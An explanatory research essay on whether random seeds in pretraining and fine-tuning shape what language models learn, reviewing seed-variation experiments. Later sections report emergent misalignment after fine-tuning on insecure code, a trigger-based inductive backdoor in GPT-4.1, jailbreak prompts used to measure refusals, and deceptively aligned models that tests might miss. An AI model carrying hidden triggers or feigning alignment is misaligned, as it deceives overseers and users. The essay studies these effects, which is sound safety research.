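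A similar experiment on a language model would be feasible if it changed only the late stages of training. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU hours for a pretraining run of 550 billion tokens. Their shortest insertion of stories took 1 billion tokens, and the conversational training after it took about 4 billion. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, one repetition of both stages would take about 180 GPU hours. Researchers could put the stories before the conversations in 20 runs and after them in another 20, with a different seed each time. This would take about 7,300 GPU hours, a little over a third of the compute for one pretraining run. But all 40 models would start from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment could not show how much pretraining had already determined.

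## Does pretraining settle what fine-tuning will teach?

Because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, pretraining could make fine-tuning runs agree in two ways. Heavy pretraining may lead every model to much the same features, so that one set of features is the most useful for a new task and every fine-tuning run relies on it. Alternatively, each pretraining run may develop its own features, partly by chance, and fine-tuning may be unable to remove these differences. All the fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model would then agree, but copies of a second model, pretrained with the same recipe and a different seed, could agree on something else.

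In the maze task, for example, one pretrained network might by chance rely on the red part of an image and another on the green. If fine-tuning didn't change this, an experimenter who fine-tuned only the first network would see every run agree, no matter how many fine-tuning seeds they used. The results wouldn't show that the pretraining seed had decided the outcome.

### One checkpoint, many fine-tuning runs

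Many seed experiments on language models have this limitation. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, for instance, all started from one published checkpoint, or saved set of weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) warn that results from a single checkpoint describe that model and may not hold for the procedure that produced it.

Researchers share checkpoints because pretraining is expensive. Sellam and colleagues estimate that one pretraining run of BERT took about 1,728 hours on Google's specialised processors. They pretrained it 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, then fine-tuned each model several times. On most ordinary test sets, two fine-tuned models agreed on more than 90% of examples, and agreement was only 1 to 2 percentage points lower when the models came from different pretraining seeds than when they shared one. The gap was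 much larger on test sets unlike the training data, which is where differences in learned goals would also appear. D'Amour and colleagues had already found a similar effect with five pretrained models.

### Straight lines between models

Robert Kirk, an AI researcher, argued for the first possibility in a short 2023 post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*. The argument relies on linear connectivity, which Frankle and colleagues used to find out when copies of a network had settled in one region. Let two models have weights θ_A and θ_B and loss *L*. The points on the straight line between them are

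θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1,

and the barrier is the largest value along the line of

*L*(θ_α) − [α*L*(θ_A) + (1 − α)*L*(θ_B)].

If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly connected, and any weighted average of them performs about as well as they do.

Two models can behave identically even when a loss barrier separates them. For example, the model *abx* computes the same function whether its weights *a* and *b* are both 1 or both −1. Either setting fits the example *x* = 1, *y* = 1 exactly, but halfway between them both weights are zero, so the output is zero and the squared error is 1.

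Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether barriers correlate with differences in behaviour. They measured the barriers between McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT on ordinary examples and used them to sort the copies into two groups. The groups scored 84.4% and 83.9% on ordinary examples. On sentence pairs that share the same words but do not follow from each other, the larger group averaged 30% and the smaller group, which had 12 copies, averaged 10%. The smaller group seems to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The larger group uses some grammar, which leads to a different shortcut.

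Juneja and colleagues also looked for a way to reorder each network's units that would bring the two groups together. They found none, so the barriers probably reflect more than a different ordering of units in the same solution. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, some copies near the edge of a group switched to the other group late in training, while those near the centre became more firmly settled in their own.

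The split depended on the fine-tuning procedure. It largely disappeared when the researchers trained the small classifier on top of BERT first and the rest of the network afterwards. Training the classifier alone is a convex problem, so every run should begin full fine-tuning from about the same weights.

Kirk combined these results with findings on RoBERTa that Juneja and colleagues report in an appendix. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies did much better than BERT's on the shared-word test and formed no clear groups. Kirk took this to mean that the copies were linearly connected, and cited evidence from other work that later RoBERTa checkpoints are more likely to produce connected copies. The proposed explanation is that a pretrained model contains many features that could solve a new task, and that with more pretraining one set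 becomes so predictive that all runs use it.

Kirk therefore expected the largest language models to resemble BERT, with different fine-tuning runs relying on different mechanisms and generalising differently. Developers usually train these models on each text only once, so pretraining stops far from convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement. Kirk thought models trained on more data for their size, such as LLaMA, might be more consistent across runs than GPT-3. Kirk wrote the post in about two hours and called the forecast speculation that experiments could test.

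The contrast with RoBERTa is weaker than Kirk's summary suggests. Juneja and colleagues report that the barriers among RoBERTa copies were about as high as those among BERT copies, so the grouping disappeared but the barriers remained. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and hyperparameters. Each set of copies came from a single checkpoint, so even if all the RoBERTa copies had been connected, copies from a second pretraining run might have ended up somewhere else. Kirk did see a related danger, that fine-tuning after heavy pretraining could be consistent but "not necessarily on a good path", and harder to redirect.

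### Later tests of the forecast

Kwok and colleagues came closest to testing the claim about longer pretraining. They fine-tuned pairs of copies from early and late checkpoints, with the weights of one copy slightly disturbed and everything else identical. They then measured the barrier between the two fine-tuned copies. In small image classifiers, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable, as Kirk's explanation predicts, and the barriers for late checkpoints were close to zero.

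Language models did not follow this pattern. On two of five tasks, the final checkpoint of a BERT model gave larger barriers than much earlier checkpoints, even though pretraining had gone through the data about 100 times. A later checkpoint of the billion-weight language model OLMo-1B also gave larger barriers when the researchers fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that very long pretraining can make a model brittle. These results count against the proposed mechanism more than against the forecast, since they show that fine-tuning a language model pretrained on trillions of tokens can still be unstable.

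Research on model merging, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models, suggests the opposite. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually stay in the same basin. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barriers between models grew as fine-tuning went on but remained moderate. That experiment used LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change and may therefore have kept the models close together. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) found larger models easier to merge.

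*Will it Merge?* (2026) compared possible reasons why some fine-tuned models merge better than others and found that the strongest predictor was the base model's existing knowledge of the fine-tuning material. This fits Kirk's mechanism rather well, since we would expect it if fine-tuning mostly selects features that pretraining has made prominent.

A successful merge shows that the averaged weights still perform the tasks, but it is weak evidence of how the separate models behave in unfamiliar situations. A direct test would fine-tune a large model many times and look for groups of runs that generalise differently, as Juneja and colleagues did with BERT. Merging experiments do not do this, so Kirk's forecast remains open. They also usually start from one checkpoint, and finding that the copies share a basin does not distinguish between the two accounts of why fine-tuning runs agree.

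### Swapping the pretrained model

To find out how much comes from pretraining, researchers have to vary the pretrained model as well. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions with example answers. They fine-tuned each model on each set with three seeds, then measured 32 biases.

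Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. A silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits, from −1 to 1. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. The original fine-tuned models leaned in opposite directions on two biases. On those two, most models kept the direction associated with their pretraining even after fine-tuning on the other model's data. The same pattern appeared in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B models that other developers had fine-tuned.

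A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap a good deal. Changing the fine-tuning seed had a modest effect on average, but for some biases the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so this compares pretraining recipes. It shows that some tendencies persist when the fine-tuning data changes, but it can't show whether another pretraining seed would have produced different ones.

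### A lottery among pretraining seeds

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language-model-style networks, changing only the seed. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared under an arbitrary name, without its coordinates, so the networks had to work out the map from the relations.

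Fine-tuning then taught the network a new task. Given four cities, it had to give the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In every training example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. Each test example mixed cities from the two regions, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Guessing scores 6%, and always giving the most common angle scores 10%.

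The networks' final pretraining losses lay within a 5% band, but their scores on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park set a threshold of 20.5%, just above the best score of models whose pretraining had kept the regions apart. Only 62 of the 278 networks passed it, and only 15 reached 30%. Pretraining loss did little to identify those 15, since only two of them were among the 27 networks with the lowest loss. Accuracy on new examples from within one region did not reliably predict success either. The median network scored 89% there, and many networks that scored that well failed the mixed test.

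The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Yang and Park chose seven pretrained networks that covered the range of results and fine-tuned each with 14 seeds. One poor network scored between 5% and 10% every time, and one good network between 31% and 36%. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance, but that figure is inflated because they deliberately included networks from both extremes. In a random sample of 43 pretrained networks with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%, which is a better estimate for the recipe as a whole.

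This is in effect a branching experiment that branches at the end of pretraining, and its result shows how little repeated fine-tuning can reveal. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the recipe's average score by pretraining *m* networks and fine-tuning each *k* times. If σ² is the total variance across runs and ρ is the share due to the pretraining seed, the variance of the estimate is

σ²[ρ/*m* + (1 − ρ)/(*mk*)].

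With ρ = 0.736, fine-tuning one pretrained network 100 times gives a mean result with a variance of about 0.74σ². Pretraining two networks and fine-tuning each once gives a variance of 0.5σ². Two full training runs are therefore more informative about the recipe than 100 fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network.

The differences appeared well before pretraining ended. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the point where each first reached a certain loss. The scores still ranged from 8% to 45%, and their correlation with the scores from the final checkpoints was 0.84. The slowest networks reached that loss only at the end of pretraining, so both of their scores come from the same checkpoint, which raises the correlation somewhat.

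Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone explained a seed's score. The researchers took ten seeds and pretrained a network for each of the 90 new pairings of one seed's initial weights with another's data order. A seed's original score predicted neither how its weights would do with other orders (*r* = −0.12) nor how its order would do with other weights (*r* = 0.02). Fourteen of the 90 networks passed the threshold, a slightly lower rate than among the original 278. A new pairing therefore behaves much like a new seed, as one would expect if small early disturbances make pretraining runs diverge. The researchers ran each pairing only once, so they could not measure how reliable any particular pairing is.

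### Copying what a good run learned

Yang and Park then suspected that good networks differ from poor ones in their representation, the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes each city. In a separate version of the experiment, they supplied each city's true coordinates to the network's layers throughout training. The average score on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. When they supplied another city's coordinates instead, the score stayed at 17%, so the gain came from the coordinates being correct.

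They also copied representations from one network to another. A poor network continued its pretraining with an added penalty,

‖*h*₅(*x*; θ) − *h*₅(*x*; θ_good)‖²,

where *h*₅ is the activity after the fifth of six layers and θ_good are the weights of a good network. The penalty stayed on during fine-tuning. Two poor networks, which had scored 10% and 7% after ordinary fine-tuning, now reached 28% and 27%.

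When the researchers trained the same two networks to match the good network's predictions on pretraining text, the predictions became more alike, but both networks scored only 7% on the mixed test. Giving this training five times the weight raised the scores only to about 10%. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers before fine-tuning and still learn different things from it, so comparing pretrained models' outputs is a poor way to check whether the seed mattered.

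Fine-tuning did not preserve the copied representation when the second stage lacked the penalty. One network rose to 20% and fell back to 13%, and the other reached only 10%. Fine-tuning can evidently change what a network learned in pretraining. The networks that generalised worst tended to be those whose weights had changed most during fine-tuning. They seem to have fitted the new examples by distorting their maps, without forming one that worked across regions.

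Yang and Park also tested whether later data could repair a gap left by pretraining. They pretrained some networks without any statement relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, then trained them on the missing relations. None of the 25 fine-tuning runs from these networks passed the threshold. If the runs failed because the data came too late, this is systematic path dependence, and comparing seeds would not reveal it because they all gave the same result. But the 25 runs came from only five pretrained networks, and 78% of ordinary networks also fail the test. Five ordinary networks would all fail about 28% of the time (0.777⁵), so the result is weaker evidence than 25 independent failures would be.

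### From cities to language models

Part of the result also holds in real language models. Yang and Park took ten public pretraining runs of Pythia-160M and ten of Pythia-410M, with runs of the same size differing only in their seeds, and fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, cities and countries. They then tested whether the models could name the country a person lived in when training had stated only the person's city and the city's country. With one fine-tuning seed per run, the smaller models scored 21% to 32% and the larger ones 30% to 54%.

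Copying a representation raised the weakest small model's score from 22% to 40%, compared with 26% when the researchers only held the model close to its own original representation. In the larger models, copying from deep layers did better than the same control in 22 of 24 settings, while copying from shallower layers helped little or did harm. Copying outputs again had little effect. However, one of the two larger models used as good examples scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as the weakest model it was meant to improve. The researchers had chosen it based on its score when fine-tuning kept its representation from changing quickly. A model's representation may therefore support an ability that ordinary fine-tuning fails to bring out.

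The replication is partial because it did not measure how the variance divides between pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. It also does not show whether independently pretrained models are always deeply different. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found that some such models become linearly connected once their internal units are aligned, though Pythia and OLMo models gave different results. Some of the differences between seeds may therefore be rearrangements of the same solution.

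The main evidence also comes from very small networks and an artificial geography task, and it concerns a capability, not a learned goal. Pretraining might influence goals in the same way, by making one interpretation of the fine-tuning data easier to learn than another. To test this, researchers would need to pretrain models with several seeds, fine-tune each one several times on data that fit two goals, and then test them in situations where the two goals lead to different behavior. The experiments with stories about AI did not do this, since they pretrained only one model per condition.

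Even when pretraining has settled an outcome, it can be hard to predict that outcome from the pretrained model. Yang and Park's best predictor was a simple probe for extracting the answer to the new task from a network's activity before fine-tuning. The 27 networks with the highest probe scores included only seven of the 15 good ones. Summaries of the shape of a network's internal map were almost useless as predictors.

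If ten fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model pursue the same goal, chance during fine-tuning probably did not determine that goal. Chance during pretraining may have, because all ten copies share a single pretraining run. The goal would then be path-dependent, even though it was the same for every fine-tuning seed.

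## Does variation between runs shrink as models grow?

The maze agents, the parentheses networks and Yang and Park's 278 networks were all tiny by current standards. If runs become more alike as models grow, the differences between seeds found in these small networks may be a poor guide to large models.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training moves these probabilities towards the frequencies found in real text. Two models that matched those frequencies perfectly would make identical predictions, whatever their seeds. Larger models match them more closely, so their predictions should vary less from seed to seed.

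### Agreement in predictions

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this on the PolyPythias models, using five seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million weights. They compared the runs' predictions at 4,662 positions in held-out text. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)],

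where *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) are the probabilities that two runs give to token *s*, and the sum covers all tokens. It is zero when the two runs make the same prediction. If one run gives two words equal chances and the other gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.74 bits. The researchers averaged it over pairs of seeds and over positions in the text.

The runs went through four phases. For about 16 steps they were alike because every run gave all tokens nearly equal probability. From then until about step 256 they became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved sharply apart, because each started to use context in a different way. After that they slowly became more alike again. The loss fell throughout, so the runs were getting better at predicting real text even while they moved apart.

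Model size made the most difference in the last phase. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest barely reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had been before training. Results on a grammar test were broadly similar. Fehlauer and colleagues also found the later phases in the MultiBERTs, which have no early checkpoints.

This is good evidence for convergence, but it is an average, and the runs did not converge equally on all tokens. They agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they had started. An average can hide this. For example, if 95% of tokens are common and their divergence falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the divergence of the rare 5% rises from 0.5 to 2, the average still falls from 0.5 to about 0.2.

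Two runs that both predict nearly as well as possible must, on average, make similar predictions. Suppose each run's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by ε, in natural-log units. By Pinsker's inequality, the average distance between their predictions is then at most √(2ε), where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens and ranges from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.02, the average distance is at most 0.2.

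Two runs with nearly the best possible loss can still disagree strongly in a few places. Suppose two continuations are equally likely at 1% of positions, and one run gives 98% probability to the first while the other gives 98% to the second. This raises each run's loss by about 1.27 units at those positions, but by only 0.013 when averaged over all positions. Both runs could therefore be within 0.02 of the best possible loss and still give nearly opposite predictions at those positions.

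The results for benchmark answers are less encouraging than those for average divergence. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models were making the same mistakes. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training.

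### Pretraining noise and fine-tuning noise

An older experiment suggests that making models larger can reduce one source of variation while increasing another. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained ten BERT models with different seeds at each of five sizes. They then fine-tuned each model five times, on tasks including the sentence-implication task that McCoy and colleagues had used.

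Overall accuracy hardly depended on the seed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points at every size. Answers to individual questions varied far more. Two copies of the largest model with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds gave different answers to 8.6% of the questions, compared with 7.2% for the smallest model.

The crossed seeds allowed the researchers to split the average error rate into three parts:

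error = bias² + pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance.

Bias is the fraction of runs of a given size that get a question wrong. The first term is the square of this bias, averaged over questions. The other two terms measure how much correctness varies with each kind of seed. From the smallest model to the largest, pretraining variance fell from 0.017 to 0.007, while fine-tuning variance rose from 0.036 to 0.043. Total variance therefore barely changed (0.053 and 0.050), but the share due to pretraining fell from about 32% to 14%.

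That share is much smaller than the 73.6% in Yang and Park's pretraining lottery. The experiments differ in many ways, but the most relevant difference is that Zhong and colleagues tested questions like those in the fine-tuning data, whereas Yang and Park tested a combination that fine-tuning had left out. A pretraining seed can have little effect on familiar questions and a much larger one on unfamiliar ones, as with the MultiBERTs. The fall in pretraining variance is therefore weak evidence that the lottery disappears as models grow.

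### Where a skill becomes learnable

Variation can also rise with size before it falls. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied skills that seem to appear suddenly once models are large enough. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each size. None of the smallest networks succeeded. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded while others still failed, so the results fell into two separate groups. In still larger networks, the share of successful runs rose gradually until most runs succeeded.

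Smaller networks could already learn the skill with a lucky seed, but someone who trained only one network per size would probably have seen a sudden jump and placed it at too large a size. The most common result jumps at the size where successes begin to outnumber failures.

The effect on variance follows from a short formula. If a share *p* of runs succeed, with an average score of μ₁, and the rest fail, with an average score of μ₀, the variance across seeds is

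*p*σ₁² + (1 − *p*)σ₀² + *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₁ − μ₀)²,

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances within the two groups. The last term is largest when half of the runs succeed. Suppose that the groups are 80 points apart and that scores within each group hardly vary. The standard deviation across seeds is then 8 points when 1% of runs succeed, 40 points when half do, and 8 points again when 99% do. Models that are too small all fail, so they agree with each other, and models that are large enough agree because they all succeed.

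Each skill could have its own range of model sizes where success depends on the seed, since harder skills need larger models. Variation on any fixed skill would then eventually shrink as models grow. But new skills would keep becoming unstable in the same way, so the number of unstable skills might not fall. A benchmark of older skills would leave out these new ones, making large models look more stable than they are.

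Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real language models. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and randomized the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer. They then trained each model further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with new random weights each time.

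When 10% of the data were MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. Some scored close to zero because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers, while others reached at least 25%, the score for guessing among four options. All 80 runs of the larger model scored about 25% or better. Raising the share of MMLU data had much the same effect as increasing model size. At 5%, most runs of the smaller model failed, and above 20% they all learned the format. The larger model's runs also split into two groups, but at lower shares of MMLU data, so increasing model size lowered the unstable range but did not remove it.

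The larger model went through its data five times and the smaller one only twice, so some of the larger model's reliability may come from the extra training. Within each size, all 80 runs shared the same pretrained weights below the replaced layers, so the pretraining seed did not vary.

Across runs, the smaller model's loss on the MMLU questions also fell into two groups (*p* < 0.001 in a test for more than one peak), so the way the researchers scored the answers did not create the split. Its loss on the training data as a whole had a single smooth peak, so someone who checked only the training loss would have had no reason to suspect that the runs had learned different things.

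All-or-nothing outcomes can also occur in much larger models. In *weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to act like a particular US president whenever a prompt contained a string of digits with that president's number hidden in it, leaving some presidents out of the training data. With some seeds, the model went from chance to perfect accuracy on the missing presidents during the second pass through the data, while with others it never learned the pattern. Again, the training loss showed no matching change.

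### Larger networks that follow different rules

A model either has a skill or lacks it, but a capable model might pursue any of several goals. One experiment by Zhao and colleagues is closer to the case of goals. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". All the question examples fitted both a grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb and is correct English, and a rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a network that always follows the grammatical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows word order scores 0%.

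With three layers, the 80 runs scored around 70%, because the networks were too small to apply either rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks applied rules more consistently, which increased the differences between seeds. Even when all the other sentences in the training data favoured the grammatical rule, some runs learned the word-order rule.

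Variation in learned goals between runs could depend on model size in the same way. By the behavioural definition, a model that cannot competently pursue either of two goals has neither, so runs of such a model cannot differ in which one they learn until the model is capable enough. Evidence that small models all behave alike is therefore little reason to expect large models to do so.

The difference might still disappear as models grow. In the MMLU experiment, a failing run also does badly on some of its training data, so more data or capacity can correct it. The question-formation examples, by contrast, don't penalise a network for following word order. But the addition networks that failed on long numbers weren't penalised for that failure either, since they could be perfect on shorter ones, and larger networks still succeeded more often. A larger network's inductive biases might likewise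 favour one goal so strongly that nearly every seed learns it. The question-formation experiment stopped at six layers, so it can't show whether this happens. Even if it does, the favoured goal may not be the intended one.

### Outliers and noisy benchmarks

The ordinary course of pretraining can also be less reliable in a larger model. Among the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues examined, only two were outliers in accuracy, and both had 410 million weights, the largest size. Both had sudden spikes in their loss. If two outliers fell at random among the 50 runs, both would be of the largest size only about 4% of the time. That is suggestive, though two runs are very few and nobody had predicted the pattern in advance. (Elgaar and Amiri saw the opposite trend when they compared curricula, since training on randomly ordered data became more stable with size.)

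One of the two outliers, seed 3, is among the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used. Including it probably made their largest models look less alike than typical runs of that size, so their evidence for convergence may be slightly stronger than it appears. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) measured which kinds of text moved a model most directly towards its final weights. They found similar patterns across seeds, except in this same run.

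The outliers also bear on whether a model's final performance can be predicted partway through training. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each run as a sequence of phases, based on statistics of its weights. The two outliers departed from the usual sequence long before their scores dropped, and phases defined on models with as few as 31 million weights were enough to identify them. But predicting a run's final performance reliably required data from at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

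Benchmark scores still depend on the seed in models with more than a billion weights. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on some benchmarks varied by 2 to 4 percentage points between seeds, and substantial differences remained even when only the initial weights changed and the data order stayed fixed. Average prediction error and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, were relatively stable.

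Allen-Zhu attributes much of the noise to abilities that have not yet emerged at this scale. The models could only guess at questions that required combining two stated facts, such as one person's birth year and the statement that someone else was born the same year. This fits the idea that scores are noisiest on tasks a model can barely learn. Scores on a benchmark that mixes easy and barely learnable questions would vary more between runs than the loss does.

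Repeated runs of still larger models are rare. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on artificial data before natural text helps a model with 3 billion weights, using three seeds per method. The effect had the same sign for all three seeds in every category of downstream task. On a grammar benchmark, it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the score of the model trained without artificial data varied by 1.6 points. So at this size, large effects can be stable across seeds even when small ones are not. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested a similar method in several languages and found unexpectedly high variance across three identical runs, both in models with 154 million weights and in larger ones.

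The stability in the 3-billion-weight experiment may also have come from its large batches, which make each training step less noisy. Developers tend to change batch size, data and learning rate along with the number of weights, so when larger models vary less, those other changes may be part of the reason.

### Two seeds and 671 billion weights

None of these results concerns anything like a goal. The closest evidence from very large models is Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned open models of 4 billion to 671 billion weights on either insecure or secure code and compared the two versions. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model graded the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. A positive shift between the two versions means the one trained on insecure code was more misaligned.

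| Model | Weights (billions) | Shift, first seed | Shift, second seed | Significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 | +4.42 | both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 | +2.29 | second seed only |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 | +1.21 | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 | +2.06 | second seed only |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 | −0.37 | neither |
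| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 | +1.00 | second seed only |

Six models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, showed no significant misalignment with either seed, and a seventh small model had no result for its second seed. The average shift tended to be larger in larger models (*r* = 0.67), mainly because of the models with more than 200 billion weights.

Both models that became misaligned with each seed have more than 200 billion weights, but this doesn't show that larger models vary less between runs. The two shifts in DeepSeek-V3.1, one of these models, are 1.36 points apart, a wider gap than in any other model. It counts as consistent because both shifts are large enough to stand out from the noise.

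The label "inconsistent" can be misleading too. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the reported *p*-values for the two shifts (0.205 and 0.010) imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points. The shifts differ by 0.95 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so there is no good evidence that the seed mattered. The evidence for a seed effect is stronger for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was not misaligned with either seed. Its shifts had opposite signs and differed by 0.70 points, or about 2.8 standard errors. This is still only moderate evidence, because there are eleven such pairs to choose from and repeated completions of one sentence are not fully independent.

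Pooling pairs of seeds across models gives a better estimate of the variance between seeds than one pair can. The estimate is half the average squared gap between the two seeds. For the eleven models with two results, the standard deviation is about 0.53 points, including random variation in the completions and the grading. It is about 0.68 points for the three models above 200 billion weights and 0.46 for the other eight. Three gaps are too few to establish that variation grows with size, but there is no sign in these results that it shrinks.

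Two seeds per model reveal little about how often an outcome occurs. If a model becomes misaligned in half of its runs, two runs will agree half of the time. Even if both runs become misaligned, the true rate could be as low as 22% without the result being surprising at the usual 5% level (√0.05 ≈ 0.22). Two seeds can show that an effect is not a one-off, and a clear difference between them would show that the seed matters, but they cannot show that every run would turn out the same way. Like other fine-tuning seeds, they also don't test the effect of the pretraining seed.

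### What agreement between large models would leave open

Even if further experiments found almost no variation in predictions between very large models, the models' goals could still differ in rare situations, which hardly affect an average over ordinary text. If two models behaved completely differently in one context out of 10,000, the average distance between their predictions would rise by at most 0.0001. Situations that never occur in the text would not affect the average at all.

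Researchers could close this gap by testing the goals of many seeds of a large model. Even if every seed pursued the same goal, systematic path dependence would still be possible, and emergent misalignment is an example. With both seeds, DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after about 40 steps of fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that after eight steps it had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task with one seed and all of it with the other, without significant misalignment. In GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate to 3% of its default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and preserved nearly all of the model's performance on the coding task.

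The choice of data also mattered. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all twelve became misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few aligned examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers made the data more uniform without changing its meaning, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

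Zhang and colleagues showed that one shared choice, the learning-rate schedule, does not have such an effect. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The starting model, which is the same for every fine-tuning seed, may therefore partly determine the outcome.

Training duration is the clearest case, because changing it only changes where training stops. Many seeds of DeepSeek-V3.1 might all become misaligned after 40 steps, even if none were misaligned after eight. A researcher who tested only one of these durations would see almost no variation between seeds, and couldn't tell from the seeds alone that the 32 additional steps made the difference.

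## What can be concluded about a frontier model that was trained once?

Developers seldom train a frontier model more than once at full size. They can test that one model thoroughly, and if the tests would detect an unintended goal, it matters little what another seed would have produced. Other runs matter when the tests might miss such a goal, as they could with a deceptively aligned model, or when a developer wants to know whether the same training recipe would work again.

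### Why developers seldom repeat full-size runs

The main reason a frontier model is trained only once is the amount of compute that repeated runs would take. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of ten language models, each with 7 billion weights, that differed only in their initial weights. Each took about 15,000 GPU hours to train. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 1.5 million GPU hours, and ten copies would need about 15 million.

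Research groups with much smaller models also limit repeat runs. The 3-billion-weight experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used about 1.07 trillion tokens, which left too little compute to repeat every configuration. *SPICE* (2026), which tests a pretraining method, has one seed per configuration. Its researchers preferred to use their compute for tuning hyperparameters, and they note that other recent pretraining studies also report single runs because of the cost. This is reasonable when the goal is a better model, since a second seed mostly shows how much the first result depended on chance.

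Repeating a training run with its original seed would not recreate the model. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences can grow during training. Chang and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-weight model two more times from its original seed, with the same data order and identical initial weights. They gave the original and new models the same safety training, then recorded how often each model answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's refusals. Across prompts, these rates correlated at 0.985 between fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, 0.844 between models from separate runs of one seed, and 0.814 between models with different pretraining seeds. Reusing the seed made the models only slightly more alike, so a frontier model is a single sample of the models its training recipe could produce, even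 if the developer has recorded the seed.

### Substitutes for a second run

A smaller replica is a complete run of the recipe on a smaller network, so it can show the effect of pretraining seeds as well as fine-tuning seeds. With a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the data, it needs about 1% of the compute, so 24 replicas together need less than a quarter of the compute of one full-size run. But a network that is too weak to understand that it is in training cannot be deceptively aligned, whatever its seed. The recipe also has to change with size. In reinforcement learning, for example, a small model may never succeed at the tasks that a large one learns from.

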